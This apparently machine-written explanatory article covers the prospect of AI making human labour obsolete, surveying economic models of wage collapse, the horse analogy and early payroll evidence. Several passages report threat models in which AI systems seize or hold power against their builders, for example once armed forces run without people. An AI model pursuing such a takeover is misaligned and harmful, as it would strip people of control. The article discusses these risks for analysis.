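# The obsolescence of human labour by AI: what it would mean, how long society would have, and how to prepare

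## What does it mean for human labour to become obsolete?

Human labour would become obsolete if artificial intelligence (AI), together with the robots it controls, could do nearly all work so well and so cheaply that employers had no reason to pay people a living wage for it. Economists have argued for two centuries about machines that replace particular kinds of worker, but researchers in AI safety, economics and political theory have studied the replacement of workers in general mostly since the 2010s. They study how people would live if nobody bought their work, and how much power ordinary people would keep. Governments and firms listen to ordinary people partly because they need their labour, and that need could disappear.

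*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) gave an early version of this idea, predicting a steady decline in the percentage of people with economically valuable skills. In the long run, "possibly within a few decades", only people who owned intelligent machines or had technologically enhanced minds would have a viable economic role. Writers on AI risk have since used several names for the prospect. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research that might lower the risk of human extinction, lists "economic displacement of humans", and *Can transformative AI shape a new age for our civilization?* (2024) lists "human obsolescence".

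### The obsolescence regime

The phrase "obsolescence regime" comes from Planned Obsolescence, a blog that the journalist Kelsey Piper and the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra started in 2023. Cotra was then a senior research analyst at Open Philanthropy, a large foundation. They wanted to reach a broader audience with ideas that had mostly been in long technical reports or their own heads. Cotra's opening post, *What we're doing here*, describes the blog's subject as a possible future in which "AI is making all the most important decisions".

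The blog calls that future the "obsolescence regime", in which people, firms and states that do not rely on AI cannot compete with those that do. This could happen without anyone forbidding human decisions. A manager could still set prices by her own judgement, but she would lose customers to rivals who let AI set them.

*AIs accelerating AI research*, another 2023 post on Planned Obsolescence, treats the regime as an end state that would likely follow soon after AI systems fully automate AI research. It leaves open whether many years of increasingly impressive assistants would come before humans are "fully obsolete", so obsolescence comes in degrees. The regime is defined by who can compete, regardless of wages, so people living under it might still be paid well to carry out decisions that AI had made. It therefore helps to split the idea in two.

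### Losing a wage and losing a contest

Economic obsolescence means that most people can no longer sell their work for enough to live on. Strategic obsolescence means that human judgement no longer determines who wins in business, politics or war.

BCG's *Why CEOs Need to Prepare for AI-Only Rivals* imagines an insurer that can illustrate both. It has no underwriters or claims adjusters, offers premiums 50% lower and settles claims in minutes. (BCG is a consultancy that sells advice to chief executives, and it concedes that no true AI-only firm exists yet, so the example is not evidence of how soon one might.) A claims adjuster at an older insurer may be as good at her job as ever, but if software can process a claim for pennies, no insurer will pay her more than that to do it. If the same thing has happened to every other job she could do, nobody will hire her at a living wage, and she is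 economically obsolete. Her employer has a different problem. It is losing customers because people set its premiums and approve its payments more slowly and less accurately than the competitor's software does. Dismissing the adjusters would cut its costs, but it would keep losing customers for as long as the board insisted on making those decisions itself.

The same thing could happen to an army. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), a proposal for how states should handle advanced AI, notes that AI systems can sift battlefield data faster than human officers, which tempts commanders to rely on automated judgements. A guest whom Rodriguez interviewed for the 80,000 Hours Podcast argued that armies have squads, platoons, companies and battalions mainly because human cognition is limited, and no commander can give direct orders to 10,000 soldiers. AI might be able to. An army that still passed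 its orders down through five layers of officers could then lose to an equally armed one that had dropped the layers.

Either condition can occur without the other. In a January 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence, Cotra calls it plausible that AI systems could take over the world and hold it while still depending on humans for key physical tasks. People would still have jobs in that world, but they would decide nothing. Alternatively, a small group of owners might direct their AI systems competently while nobody else could earn a living. The difference matters for remedies because a state could replace all the lost wages and still leave its citizens completely reliant on AI, an outcome that *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warns about.

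### Three grades of economic obsolescence

The marginal product of labour is the extra output from one more hour of human work. If an extra hour of a baker's time yields 12 loaves, and each loaf brings in £2 after ingredients, that hour is worth £24 to the bakery. In a competitive market the wage tends towards £24, because a bakery that offered much less would lose its bakers to a rival and one that offered more would lose money on them. The wage therefore depends on the value the last hour adds, however skilled or exhausting the work is.

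The labour share is the part of national income that people receive for work, as opposed to the part that goes to owners of capital such as machines, land and software. The average hourly wage is then

$$w = \frac{s \cdot Y}{L}$$

where $Y$ is national income, $L$ is the number of hours worked and $s$ is the labour share. The subsistence wage is the lowest wage on which a person can live. It depends on the prices of food, shelter and energy, so it can rise although nothing about the worker or the job has changed.

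The mildest grade is a falling share, in which labour's part of income shrinks while wages keep rising. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* says that as machines do more of the work, more of the rewards go to machine owners and less to workers. Under the formula, this need not make anyone poorer. If income per hour worked triples while the labour share drops from 60% to 30%, the wage rises by half. Owners' income per hour worked grows more than fivefold, so workers end up richer than they were but far behind the owners.

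A much worse grade is labour below subsistence, where human work still produces something of value, but less than it costs to stay alive. Suppose a person adds £2 an hour to output when food and rent come to £6 an hour. Employers would still hire at £2, so full employment would be no protection. This could happen because wages fall or because necessities become more expensive. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) cites 2018 work by the economists Korinek and Stiglitz, who considered whether AI could bring back Malthusian conditions, in which a growing population presses against limited resources. In their scenario, the growing population consists of machines that replace human labour and multiply quickly. The competition makes basic necessities unaffordable for humans, who by then may also be too weak to defend their property.

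At the last grade, no net value, human work adds nothing once the employer has paid for supervision. A volunteer who asked for no wage would still get no job, because checking and correcting the work would cost more than the work was worth. Cotra has the clearest account of this condition, in another 2026 post on Planned Obsolescence. She takes a sector of the economy and considers how far its output would fall if all the humans in it disappeared. Throughout history the answer has been 100% in every major sector. A modern farm has tractors and combine harvesters, but without people they would stand still and everyone would starve. She then defines three milestones:

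- adequacy, when removing the humans costs less than 100% of output, so that machines can just about limp along by themselves;
- parity, when removing the AI systems would slow the sector down more than removing the humans;
- supremacy, when output would go up if the humans left.

AI has already reached supremacy in chess. A human paired with a chess program can hold a draw against another program by deferring to the partner on every move, but contributes nothing. Cotra writes that once a whole sector is like chess, it is "no longer worth the overhead to deal with humans", or even the cost of their food.

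Wages do not follow directly from her milestones. The milestones measure what would happen if all workers left at once, whereas a wage depends on how much the last hour of work adds. An industry might lose half its output if all its workers left, even if one worker more or less made almost no difference, and its pay could already be below subsistence. So wages could collapse well before supremacy. Her strongest claim about supremacy also covers only goals with a physical result that an outsider could verify, such as mining ore or launching a rocket. It does not cover work that customers want done by a human because the worker is human.

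It is also uncertain whether the no-net-value grade would ever arrive across the economy. Cotra's January post describes a related milestone, a self-sufficient AI population. This means AI systems that, with the chips, power stations and robots behind them, could go on copying themselves indefinitely if every human died. They would have to repair power grids, mine quartz, etch chips and eventually invent new technology. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree almost completely about this milestone. Cotra thinks it is close, and Lee thinks it might never come. If Lee is right, some people's work will always be indispensable. Those people would benefit, but a few irreplaceable technicians would not keep up everyone else's wages.

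### Why it counts as a risk of its own

When Douthat interviewed the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, he remarked that people may take "human obsolescence" to mean that they have lost their job and are now poor. That describes ordinary technological unemployment, which can be severe for the people it hits but leaves other work to move to. When machines took over most farm labour, the children of farm workers went into factories and then offices. CFG's *AI labour shocks* contrasts those earlier waves, which mainly affected routine manual jobs, with AI, which is also reaching professional roles.

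Human labour becomes obsolete, in a break with the past, only if AI can also do the jobs to which displaced workers would move, including jobs that do not exist yet. Until then, a redundant lawyer can retrain as an electrician, however many other occupations are threatened. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* defines human-level AI agents as able to do everything a human could do. But that definition does not cover what the AI would cost to run, and a worker who is cheaper than the AI keeps her job. Whether wages would collapse therefore depends on the economics of AI as well as its abilities.

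The other familiar danger is a hostile takeover, in which AI systems seize power against the wishes of the people who built them. Unlike obsolescence, this requires AI that disobeys. "Alignment" is the field's word for making AI systems do what their designers intend. In the blog's second post, *"Aligned" shouldn't be a synonym for "good"*, Cotra argues that even perfect alignment means only that AI systems will not want to deliberately disregard that intent, which is not enough to make AI good for the world. Her main example, quoted by a reader in the LessWrong discussion of *New blog Planned Obsolescence*, is that Google could use perfect alignment techniques to train models that were fully motivated to raise advertising revenue, sell customers' private information or censor videos critical of Xi Jinping, depending on what Google asked for.

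Human labour could become obsolete even if every AI system obeyed its owner. Suppose one firm tells its AI system to cut costs, and the system does so by taking over the work of the staff. Customers prefer the cheaper product, so a competitor that wants to keep its employees loses sales until it copies the first firm or closes. The people who used to do the work lose their wages, although every AI system did as its owner asked and every customer bought freely. *Gradual Disempowerment* quotes an earlier paper's description of this pattern, that under competition "what is effective becomes mandatory". In *Extinction-level capitalism*, Butterick makes a similar argument about democracy, which he thinks AI will corrode even if it works as intended and no one uses it maliciously.

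Customers would also have good reasons to use AI willingly. In *AI-Generated Audio for Planned Obsolescence*, Cotra and Piper trace both the fears and the hopes about AI to the belief that it may be possible to build minds that can do everything humans can do and much more. Such minds could save countless lives and make everyone far healthier and wealthier. People will want these benefits, which makes obsolescence harder to resist than an attack.

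Several readers in the LessWrong discussion doubted that "aligned" and "good" can be separated so neatly. One argued that to do what a chief executive really wants, a very powerful AI system would need to understand goodness at least as well as the executive does, or it might cover the planet in advertising servers, and that a system with this understanding would be most of the way to being good. The argument has some force against worries about AI that follows instructions carelessly or too literally, but much less against worries about obsolescence, because no chief executive in the story above wants mass poverty. Each wants lower costs, and an AI system that understood this perfectly would deliver them. The same side of the discussion conceded that something would have gone wrong if very sophisticated AI systems just carried out corporate orders in a business-as-usual way, and that it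 need not be an alignment problem.

### Automation, takeover or neither

The most serious doubt about obsolescence is whether it is a separate category at all. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) sorts opinion into schools, and obsolescence falls between two of them. A "replacement" school expects AI to take over some or most human tasks, perhaps nearly all of them, without overturning existing economic and geopolitical arrangements. Another expects humans to lose control of AI, either in a sudden takeover or gradually, as AI replaces them in every social function. On this classification, obsolescence is either ordinary automation or the first stage of a takeover. Cotra's own writing supports the takeover reading. She argues that by the time AI reached supremacy in producing AI, every country's defence would depend on armed forces that ran without people, and AI systems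 could easily seize power "if they wanted to".

Part of this is correct. A falling share with rising wages is familiar automation, and calling it obsolescence would be an exaggeration. The other two grades are harder to absorb. No industrial economy has gone through a general and permanent fall of wages below subsistence, so the experience of past automation is weak evidence about how people would cope with one. (It also means that the case for expecting such a fall rests on argument rather than observation.)

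Obsolescence and takeover are worth keeping apart because they need different remedies, even if one could lead to the other. Supremacy would make it easy for AI systems to take over "if they wanted to", but whether they did would depend on alignment. Even if alignment succeeded, people would still have no wages and little to bargain with. *ARCHES* describes how humanity would lose its "trade leverage" over corporations if they could sustain and expand an economy entirely without humans. Perfectly obedient AI would not give the claims adjuster her job back. A guaranteed income might keep her fed, but it would not stop AI systems that had turned on their owners.

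Plans for living without wages are most useful if AI stays obedient for decades. If AI capable of doing nearly all work turned out to be disobedient, obsolescence might last only briefly before something worse replaced it, and those plans would be of little use.

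## Could wages collapse while the economy grows?

Wages could collapse in a growing economy if labour's share of income fell faster than income rose. For example, if income per hour worked grew tenfold while the labour share dropped from 60% to 3%, the average wage would halve. The economist Philip Trammell writes in a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that in almost any economic model, full automation greatly raises output and greatly cuts the labour share. Economists disagree about which change would be larger, and their answers depend on assumptions that can look minor, such as whether land is scarce.

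### New tasks and the lump of labour

Economists often study automation with a task model, which Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed in papers from 2018 onwards. In this model, output comes from many tasks, and firms give each task to people or machines, whichever costs less. Suppose software takes over the bookkeeping at an accountancy firm. The bookkeepers then compete for the remaining tasks, such as advising clients, which pulls wages down. Economists call this the displacement effect. But the software also makes accounts cheaper, so clients order more of them and the firm needs more advisers. This productivity effect pushes wages up. New tasks, such as checking the software's work, push them up further.

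So far, higher productivity and new tasks have more than offset the downward pressure of automation on wages. The economics writer Noah Smith (2024), in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, notes that the median American earned about 50% more in 2022 than in 1974, after inflation. People also do a much wider variety of work than they used to, including jobs that didn't exist in 1950, such as digital media marketing.

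This history is behind an old objection to predictions of mass unemployment. As Brynjolfsson and McAfee explain it, cheaper production lowers prices, buyers want more, and firms need more workers to meet the demand. The mistake of assuming that there is only a fixed amount of work to share out is called the "lump of labour fallacy". The amount of work indeed has no fixed limit, but people would not necessarily do the extra work. If demand for accounts tripled, and software could do the bookkeeping, the advising and the checking, an accountancy firm would buy three times as much software rather than hire more people.

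New tasks wouldn't keep wages up either if machines could do those too. Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, argue that new jobs mostly rearrange old elementary tasks. (They use AGI, or artificial general intelligence, to mean AI that can perform every task a human can.) Their example is prompt engineering, which means writing instructions for AI systems. A prompt engineer decides what output she wants, drafts an instruction, reads the result and decides whether to try again. People did all of those things long before the job existed. A machine that could do every elementary task could therefore do a new job of this kind as soon as it was created.

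The lump of labour objection therefore holds only while there are some elementary tasks that machines cannot do. It also concerns the number of jobs, which is a poor guide to pay. Barnett (2025), in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level*, an article for the research institute Epoch AI, points out that a job can always appear for someone willing to work for next to nothing.

### Comparative advantage and the price of a chip-hour

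Smith has a better defence of wages, based on comparative advantage. A producer has a comparative advantage in a good if they give up less of other goods to make it than another producer would. Everybody has a comparative advantage in something, even if AI is better than them at everything, because it depends on what else they could have done with the time.

Smith gives the example of a doctor. Suppose that a certain amount of computing can produce $1,000 of value by running an AI doctor for a one-hour appointment, while a human doctor produces only $200. If the same computing could produce $2,000 of value by running an AI electrical engineer, using it for the appointment would lose $1,000. It makes sense to leave the appointment to the human, even though she produces a fifth as much value as the AI doctor, because computing is limited and her work doesn't use it up.

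The doctor keeps her job, but the most it can pay depends on what AI chips could earn doing other work. Suppose that in an hour a person can make one unit of good A or one unit of good B, while an AI chip can make 100 A or 10 B. The chip is better at both, but it gives up ten A for every B it makes and the person gives up only one, so the person has a comparative advantage in B. If A sells for $3, the chip earns $300 an hour making A. Switching it to B would be worthwhile only if 10 B sold for at least $300, or $30 each. A person making B can therefore earn up to $30 an hour.

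Now suppose that chips multiply until A sells for $0.02. A chip-hour then earns $2 and a chip can make a B for $0.20, so nobody will pay a person more than $0.20 an hour to make Bs. The ceiling on her wage has fallen by more than 99%, even though she still gives up one A for each B and so has kept her comparative advantage.

Critics of the argument have made the same point more generally. *Why I'm worried about job loss*, a 2026 reply to another optimist, observes that comparative advantage does not determine wages, the number of jobs or who gets the gains. *On comparative advantage and AGI* adds that no economic law guarantees a job for everyone who wants one.

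Smith responds to people who expect computing to become very cheap by arguing that AI makes society richer, and a richer society spends more, which drives up the price of AI's best uses. Smith concludes that the opportunity cost of using AI for anything else keeps rising "without limit". This confuses the total value of chips with the value of each one. If the world went from a million chip-hours worth $300 each to a billion worth $2 each, total spending on chips would rise from $300 million to $2 billion, but the wage ceiling depends on the price per chip-hour, which would fall. Smith would be right if demand grew faster than the supply of chips, but comparative advantage does not determine whether it would.

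A better reply for him is that an hour at the maximum wage bought ten A when A sold for $3, and still buys ten when A sells for $0.02. If everything else the worker buys has become cheaper in the same proportion, she is no poorer. For example, if a day's food and rent used to cost $60, they took two hours' work at $30 an hour. If their price falls 150-fold along with A's, to $0.40, they still take two hours' work. If it stays at $60, they take 300 hours' work, and she cannot live on her wage. So plentiful chips impoverish her only if something she needs does not get cheaper along with the things that machines make.

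### Wages that rise and then fall

Korinek and Suh work out how wages would move as machines took over more and more tasks. They rank tasks by complexity, which they would prefer to measure by how much computing a machine needs to do them. Adding up numbers in a spreadsheet needs very little, whereas walking on two legs over uneven ground needs a lot, though people find it easy. At any time there is a threshold. Machines or people can do the tasks below it, but only people can do the tasks above it, and the threshold rises as computing improves. Total output is

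$$Y = A\left[\int y(i)^{\frac{\sigma-1}{\sigma}}\,d\Phi(i)\right]^{\frac{\sigma}{\sigma-1}}$$

where $A$ is the level of technology, $y(i)$ is the amount of task $i$ that people and machines do, and $\Phi(i)$ is the fraction of tasks no more complex than $i$. The number $\sigma$ measures how easily extra work on one task can make up for a shortage in another. They set it below 1, which makes this difficult, much as a hospital cannot make up for a missing surgeon by hiring more porters.

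The results depend on a race between automation and the accumulation of capital. Let $\Phi$ now be the fraction of tasks that machines can do, $K$ the amount of capital and $L$ the amount of labour, in units that make one of each equally good at an automated task. People remain scarce, and a unit of labour earns more than a unit of capital, as long as

$$\frac{K}{L} > \frac{\Phi}{1-\Phi}$$

The right-hand side is 1 when machines can do half of all tasks, 9 when they can do 90% and 99 when they can do 99%. Keeping people scarce therefore takes more and more machines per worker as automation spreads. Once the economy has too few machines, the tasks that only people can do no longer employ everybody. Some people return to tasks that machines can also do, and the wage drops to what a unit of capital earns.

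Wages start falling before this point. In one of their examples, there are ten units of capital for each unit of labour, and tasks are very hard to substitute for one another. Total wages climb steeply until machines can do about 80% of tasks. They start to fall sharply at about 83%, and have lost 85% of their value by the time machines can do 91%. Workers gain from automation for most of the process, and they could not tell from the earlier rise in wages that further automation would ruin them.

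That example holds capital fixed. In reality, automation makes investment more profitable, people build more machines, and the extra machines make the remaining human tasks more valuable. If there are always some tasks left for people, whether wages keep rising depends on how quickly those tasks disappear. Korinek and Suh show that wages grow for ever if

$$\lambda g < \frac{A-\rho-\delta}{\eta}$$

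where $\lambda g$ is the fraction of the remaining human-only tasks that machines take over each year. The right-hand side is how fast capital can grow in the long run. It is higher when capital is productive ($A$), and lower when capital wears out quickly ($\delta$), when people are impatient to consume ($\rho$) or when they dislike putting off consumption ($\eta$). With the values in their simulations, the limit works out at 18% a year. Up to 9% a year, faster automation even makes wages grow faster. Between 9% and 18% it slows their growth, and above 18% wages collapse and never recover.

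They then simulate four futures:

| Scenario | Tasks that only people can do | Wages |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never run out | Rise roughly with output, at about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Run out after 20 years | Rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Run out after 5 years | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Shrink very quickly, but some always remain | Collapse, then begin to recover around year 9 |

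Wages could collapse while the economy grows, at least in this model. In the baseline AGI scenario, output eventually grows by 18% a year, doubling about every four years, while the wage falls by nearly two-thirds, from about 1.4 at the model's starting values to 0.5, and stays there. Wages also fall in the bout-of-automation scenario, even though people never become replaceable at everything, and the recovery takes nine years, a long time to go without an income. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024), which summarises the same scenarios, warns that wages may decline if automation moves too quickly "even if full automation is never reached".

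The prediction that wages would collapse is more convincing than any estimate of how far they would fall. Trammell argues that economic theory gives no guidance on where wages would settle once machines replaced people perfectly, and that Korinek and Suh get a low figure because of an arbitrary choice in how they extend today's economy to that point. In his own example, full automation raises wages if a robot that can replace a worker takes far more capital to build than the worker's tools do, and lowers them if robots are cheap.

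Korinek and Suh also hold technology constant in their main simulations, apart from automation. When they let machines do research as well, advances in technology eventually raise wages again, even after a collapse. They think such rapid progress is likely, but that shortages of fixed resources would eventually hold it back.

### A wage equal to the computing it saves

Restrepo, one of the originators of the task model, reaches a more reassuring conclusion about the level of wages and a bleaker one about labour's share. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that AGI can do all useful work if it has enough computing, and that computing grows without limit. (He discloses that he sits on an advisory council for Anthropic, one of the main AI developers.)

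He divides work into two kinds. The economy cannot keep growing without more bottleneck work, such as producing energy, growing food, moving goods or keeping order. It can keep growing without more supplementary work, even if people value it. He suggests that this second kind includes the arts, hospitality, customer support and perhaps academic economics.

Machines eventually do every kind of bottleneck work, though people may go on doing some of it alongside them. This holds even though comparative advantage seems to imply that AI and people should each do different work. If only people grew food while AI did everything else, the number of people would limit the supply of food, and the rest of the economy could not grow much further without more food. It would then be worth moving some computing into farming. Restrepo compares AI to a large country trading with a small one. The large country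 makes both goods, so its costs set the prices at which they trade.

If all work is bottleneck work, output in the long run becomes

$$Y = A\left(Q + \sum_s c_s H_s\right)$$

Here $Q$ is the amount of computing, $A$ is the output from each unit of computing, $H_s$ is the number of people with skill $s$, and $c_s$ is the computing needed to do whichever of such a person's tasks needs the most. In today's economy, machines and workers multiply each other's output, so better machines make a worker more valuable. The plus sign means that a worker here only adds to the total, as a few extra chips in a data centre would, and earns $A c_s$, the value of the computing she saves. If it takes $40 of computing to replace an hour of plumbing, a plumber earns $40 an hour. People in supplementary work that nobody has automated earn less than this, because firms would automate the work if they cost more.

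Output grows with $Q$, but this wage does not, so labour's share of income tends to zero. Restrepo cites estimates of up to $10^{18}$ operations a second for a human brain and up to $10^{54}$ for all the computers that civilisation might eventually build. At those upper limits, eight billion brains would supply less than one part in $10^{26}$ of the total. He writes that the economy would collapse if half of all workers stopped working today, but that "we would not be missed" in the AGI world.

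Total wages would still be no lower than before AGI. Restrepo imagines that some workers set up a zone without AGI and produce as they did before. They would earn at least their old wages there. If the AGI economy paid workers less in total than that, moving them into the zone would raise output, which is impossible in a competitive economy that already uses everyone in the most productive way.

Wages collapse in Korinek and Suh's model but not in Restrepo's mainly because the starting points differ. In Korinek and Suh's model, too, the wage never falls below what people would earn if machines did nothing. But today's workers earn much more than that, because they have tractors, lorries and computers to work with. When automation in Korinek and Suh's model is complete, the return on a unit of capital is roughly three times what it was at the start. Workers in a zone without AGI would have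 to pay that higher price for their tractors out of their wages. Restrepo's guarantee applies where computing and human skill are the only scarce inputs, and he accepts that it fails if people and AI also compete for other finite resources. An individual's wage can also fall while total wages rise.

Trammell describes a related way wages could collapse without any shortage of natural resources. If machines that work alone improve faster than the tools people use, investors will move their money from the tools to the machines. If the gap keeps growing, only the most necessary tools will remain worth paying for, and wages will fall towards zero. He thinks economists often overlook this possibility because their models treat all capital as the same.

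How disruptive the transition was would also depend on the price of computing. If computing is scarce, firms in Restrepo's model automate a task only when they can afford the chips. Total wages rise throughout, and although particular skills lose value for a while, people have time to move to other tasks. If computing is plentiful and firms are waiting only for better software, they automate a task as soon as the software works. Workers can suddenly lose a large part of their pay, and a skill always loses value abruptly when software becomes able to do the last task that needed it.

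Korinek and Suh's version is worse for wages, even when chips are scarce. They consider a group of tasks that software has just become able to do, but for which nobody has yet installed chips. At first, people do all of these tasks. As chips are installed, they compete with people and the wage falls. Once people no longer do any of those tasks, further chips make the remaining human work more productive and the wage rises again. A shortage of chips would therefore delay the fall in wages but not prevent it.

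### Some workers would lose first

Long before AI can do everything, it could lower the wages of the people it competes with most directly. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) study this stage by dividing workers into three groups. Substitutable workers do jobs that AI can also do, such as customer service, translation and routine coding. Complementary workers, such as machine learning engineers, are needed to build AI, though they can also work elsewhere. The remaining workers, including doctors, teachers and managers, use AI but neither build it nor compete with it.

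AI has no effect until it passes a minimum level of productivity. After that, a firm can buy AI instead of hiring a substitutable worker, so the worker can earn no more than the AI costs. As AI gets cheaper, these workers' wages fall in absolute terms, even though total output is rising. The wages of doctors and teachers rise in line with output. The engineers' wages rise faster, because every other employer has to outbid the AI industry to hire them.

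The wage gap between engineers and substitutable workers depends only on how productive AI is, not on the size of each group. If both groups matter equally in building AI, the model's equations imply that doubling AI's productivity quadruples the ratio of their wages. Anyone who managed to retrain as an engineer would gain a great deal, but this would not narrow the gap for those who didn't. A monopoly over AI would narrow the gap, because a monopolist would charge more for AI and fewer people would be replaced, but it would also lower total output.

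These results assume that AI can never replace the engineers or the doctors. If AI learned to build AI, it could replace the engineers too. Korinek and Suh examine what happens when AI automates steadily more skilled work. In their scenario, a shrinking group of the most skilled workers earns more and more, while everyone whose work has been automated earns only as much as the capital that could replace them. Average wages could look healthy for years while most people's wages collapsed.

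Scenarios for the next few years are much milder. In the most extreme case in Anthropic's *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, output is 32% higher by 2030. Wages in occupations that mainly involve thinking are 11.5% below where they would have been without AI, and wages elsewhere grow faster than they otherwise would. That would hurt many people, but it is a long way from wages below subsistence. (Evidence on which jobs AI is already affecting is a separate matter, as is the demand for services that customers want from a human.)

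### Land, energy and the chance of wages below subsistence

The most direct argument for wages below subsistence is the Malthusian one, in which machines compete with people for limited resources. Barnett sets it out with a simple formula:

$$Y = A L^a K^b W^c, \quad a+b+c=1$$

$L$ is labour, which now includes AI workers as well as human ones, $K$ is capital, and $W$ is land, which is fixed in supply. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, each worker has a thousandth as much land to work with, and wages fall.

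If landowners receive 10% of income, so that $c = 0.1$, a thousandfold expansion would only halve the wage, and a doubling of technology would cancel the loss. This fits Trammell's view that the effect is weak, since natural resources receive a fairly small share of income today. But land rents would rise about 500-fold, so an hour's wage would pay for the use of only a thousandth as much land. Better technology would not change this, because in the formula it raises wages and rents alike. The effect on a family's standard of living would depend on how much land it took to feed and house them. Farmers could partly compensate by using more machinery on less land.

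In Korinek and Suh's business-as-usual scenario, wages rise forever. When they add a fixed resource, such as land, with only a 10% share, wages peak after about 10 years, and after 25 years people earn no more than capital does, even though some tasks always remain that only people can do. These dates are probably too early, because technology in the simulation improves only through automation. But the result shows that an endless supply of human tasks does not protect wages if a shortage of something else limits growth.

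Barnett expects the shortage to change over time. In the short run, AI workers could multiply faster than the factories, roads and railways they need. The world's computing power doubles every few years, whereas doubling the American railway network would be a huge task. Wages would then fall because there would be too many workers for the available equipment. But AI could also speed up construction and invention, which Barnett thinks might keep wages stable or rising for many years.

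He is more pessimistic about the long run, because invention must eventually run out. Productivity growth of only 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about $10^{129}$, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once technology stopped improving, more AI workers would lower wages, as population growth did before the Industrial Revolution. Back then, if wages fell below subsistence, people starved, and the shortage of workers pushed wages back up. AI workers need electricity rather than food, so if running them cost less than keeping a person alive, competition could push wages below what a human needs and keep them there.

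Barnett guesses that human wages have about a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence by 2045, and a 2 in 3 chance by 2125. These guesses allow for regulation that protects workers, customers who prefer humans, and a period in which people do not trust AI with important decisions, but they do not come from his formula. The argument about the limits of invention may be sound, but it could take centuries or millennia to matter. A collapse by 2045 would have to come mostly from a shortage of factories and equipment, and he thinks faster progress could outweigh that shortage. His figure for 2045 therefore has much weaker support than his general claim that wages would eventually fall.

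He is also estimating wages, which are only one source of income. In *Life after work*, Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) expect living standards to rise sharply even as wages collapse, because people would have other income, such as returns on investments. They wrote this for Mechanize, a company that wants to automate work and so has an interest in an optimistic forecast. Whether their forecast came true would depend on who owned the capital.

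Scarcity can therefore help or harm workers, depending on what is scarce. A shortage of AI chips raises the wage ceiling by making it more expensive to replace a person, and people do not need chips to live. A shortage of land or energy raises the cost of living, because people need both. Smith thinks chips may be the tighter limit. He cites Rock's Law, a rule of thumb that the cost of a chip factory doubles every four years. Energy prices have changed little over time, so something other than energy must be making the factories more expensive. Korinek and Suh reply, in effect, that people can always build more chip factories but cannot make more land. Land would therefore stay scarce permanently, even if chips could also stay scarce for a long time.

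### The comparison with horses

Many predictions of mass unemployment have been wrong, but the economist Wassily Leontief thought that horses showed why it might be a mistake to dismiss another one. In *The Long-Term Impact of Technology on Employment and Unemployment* (1983), he predicted that the role of humans in production would shrink "just as the role of horses in agricultural production decreased" until tractors had replaced them all.

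Horses benefited from technology for a long time. According to figures from Brynjolfsson and McAfee in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, the number of horses and mules in the United States grew sixfold between 1840 and 1900, to more than 21 million. Railways and the telegraph spread over the same decades and replaced horses in some jobs, such as pulling stagecoaches. The internal combustion engine came next, and *Learning (more) from horse employment history* reports that the American horse population fell 85% between 1910 and 1960. An observer in 1900 who expected the previous sixty years of growth to continue would have been wrong, for much the same reason that the plunge in Korinek and Suh's example could not be predicted from rising wages.

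Productivity, measured as output per worker, can rise even as workers become less necessary. *Is Technological Unemployment Inevitable* (Leontief, 1979) criticises the habit of dividing output by the number of workers and treating the result as a measure of what workers contribute. If farmers replace horses with tractors and the harvest stays the same, the harvest per remaining horse goes up, and it goes up fastest when few horses are left.

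So far the prediction has not come true for people. *Learning (more) from horse employment history* notes that American unemployment topped 10% in 1982, when Leontief was giving his warnings, but has generally stayed far below that since, and that median real wages have not fallen. The obvious explanation is that people could move to other work, whereas horses could do little except pull and carry things. The comparison with horses applies much better to a technology that could replace every human skill.

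Horses also kept a comparative advantage in pulling things, but people still replaced them. Smith explains that horses needed city land for their stables and people's time for their care, and both became more valuable for other uses. A horse's wage was in effect its upkeep, and its owner stopped paying when the horse's work was no longer worth that much. Smith thinks humans could be priced out of energy in the same way. If AI became valuable enough, its owners could bid up the price of energy until ordinary people could not afford fuel or even food.

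He expects governments to step in before that happens, since people have more influence over governments than horses did. When he reposted his essay in 2026, he recommended laws to stop data centres from using too much of the land and energy that people need. In the example with goods A and B, a limit on chips that kept the price of A at $3 would also keep the wage ceiling at $30, but everyone would pay 150 times more for A than they would without the limit. Korinek and Suh find a similar trade-off when they let a government slow automation to protect wages. In their baseline AGI scenario, the government would start doing so in year 14, and wages would then grow instead of collapsing. The economy would lose little output at first, but eventually it would give up almost everything it could have produced.

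## Which work is AI taking over, and which would people keep?

By late 2026, AI could do many office tasks but had replaced few whole jobs. Its clearest apparent effect is in the United States, where firms have been hiring fewer young people for work such as programming and customer service. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused. The main studies have found nothing like the collapse in wages that Korinek and Suh predict if machines take over nearly all tasks.

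### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

The most detailed evidence comes from payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) uses data from ADP, which runs payrolls for firms with over 26 million American workers. It follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026, covering between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month. It sorts occupations into five groups by "exposure", an estimate of how far language models could take over their tasks. Software developers and customer service staff are in the most exposed group, and home health aides are near the bottom of the ranking.

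The study found no widespread loss of jobs. Across all ages, employment in its sample grew by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. It grew by about 4% even in the group of jobs most exposed to AI. Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups and rose by about 10% in the other three. For every 100 young workers in the exposed jobs at the start, there would have been 110 by June 2026 if employment had kept pace with the other groups. There were 89, a shortfall of 19%, up from 15% in July 2025. Older workers show no comparable gap.

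Firms have mostly done this by hiring fewer young people. They have not dismissed more of them, and young workers in the most exposed jobs have become less likely to leave, as have those in other jobs. One possible reason the young suffer first is that AI is good at written knowledge, which is most of what a new graduate has to offer, and worse at what people learn over years in a job.

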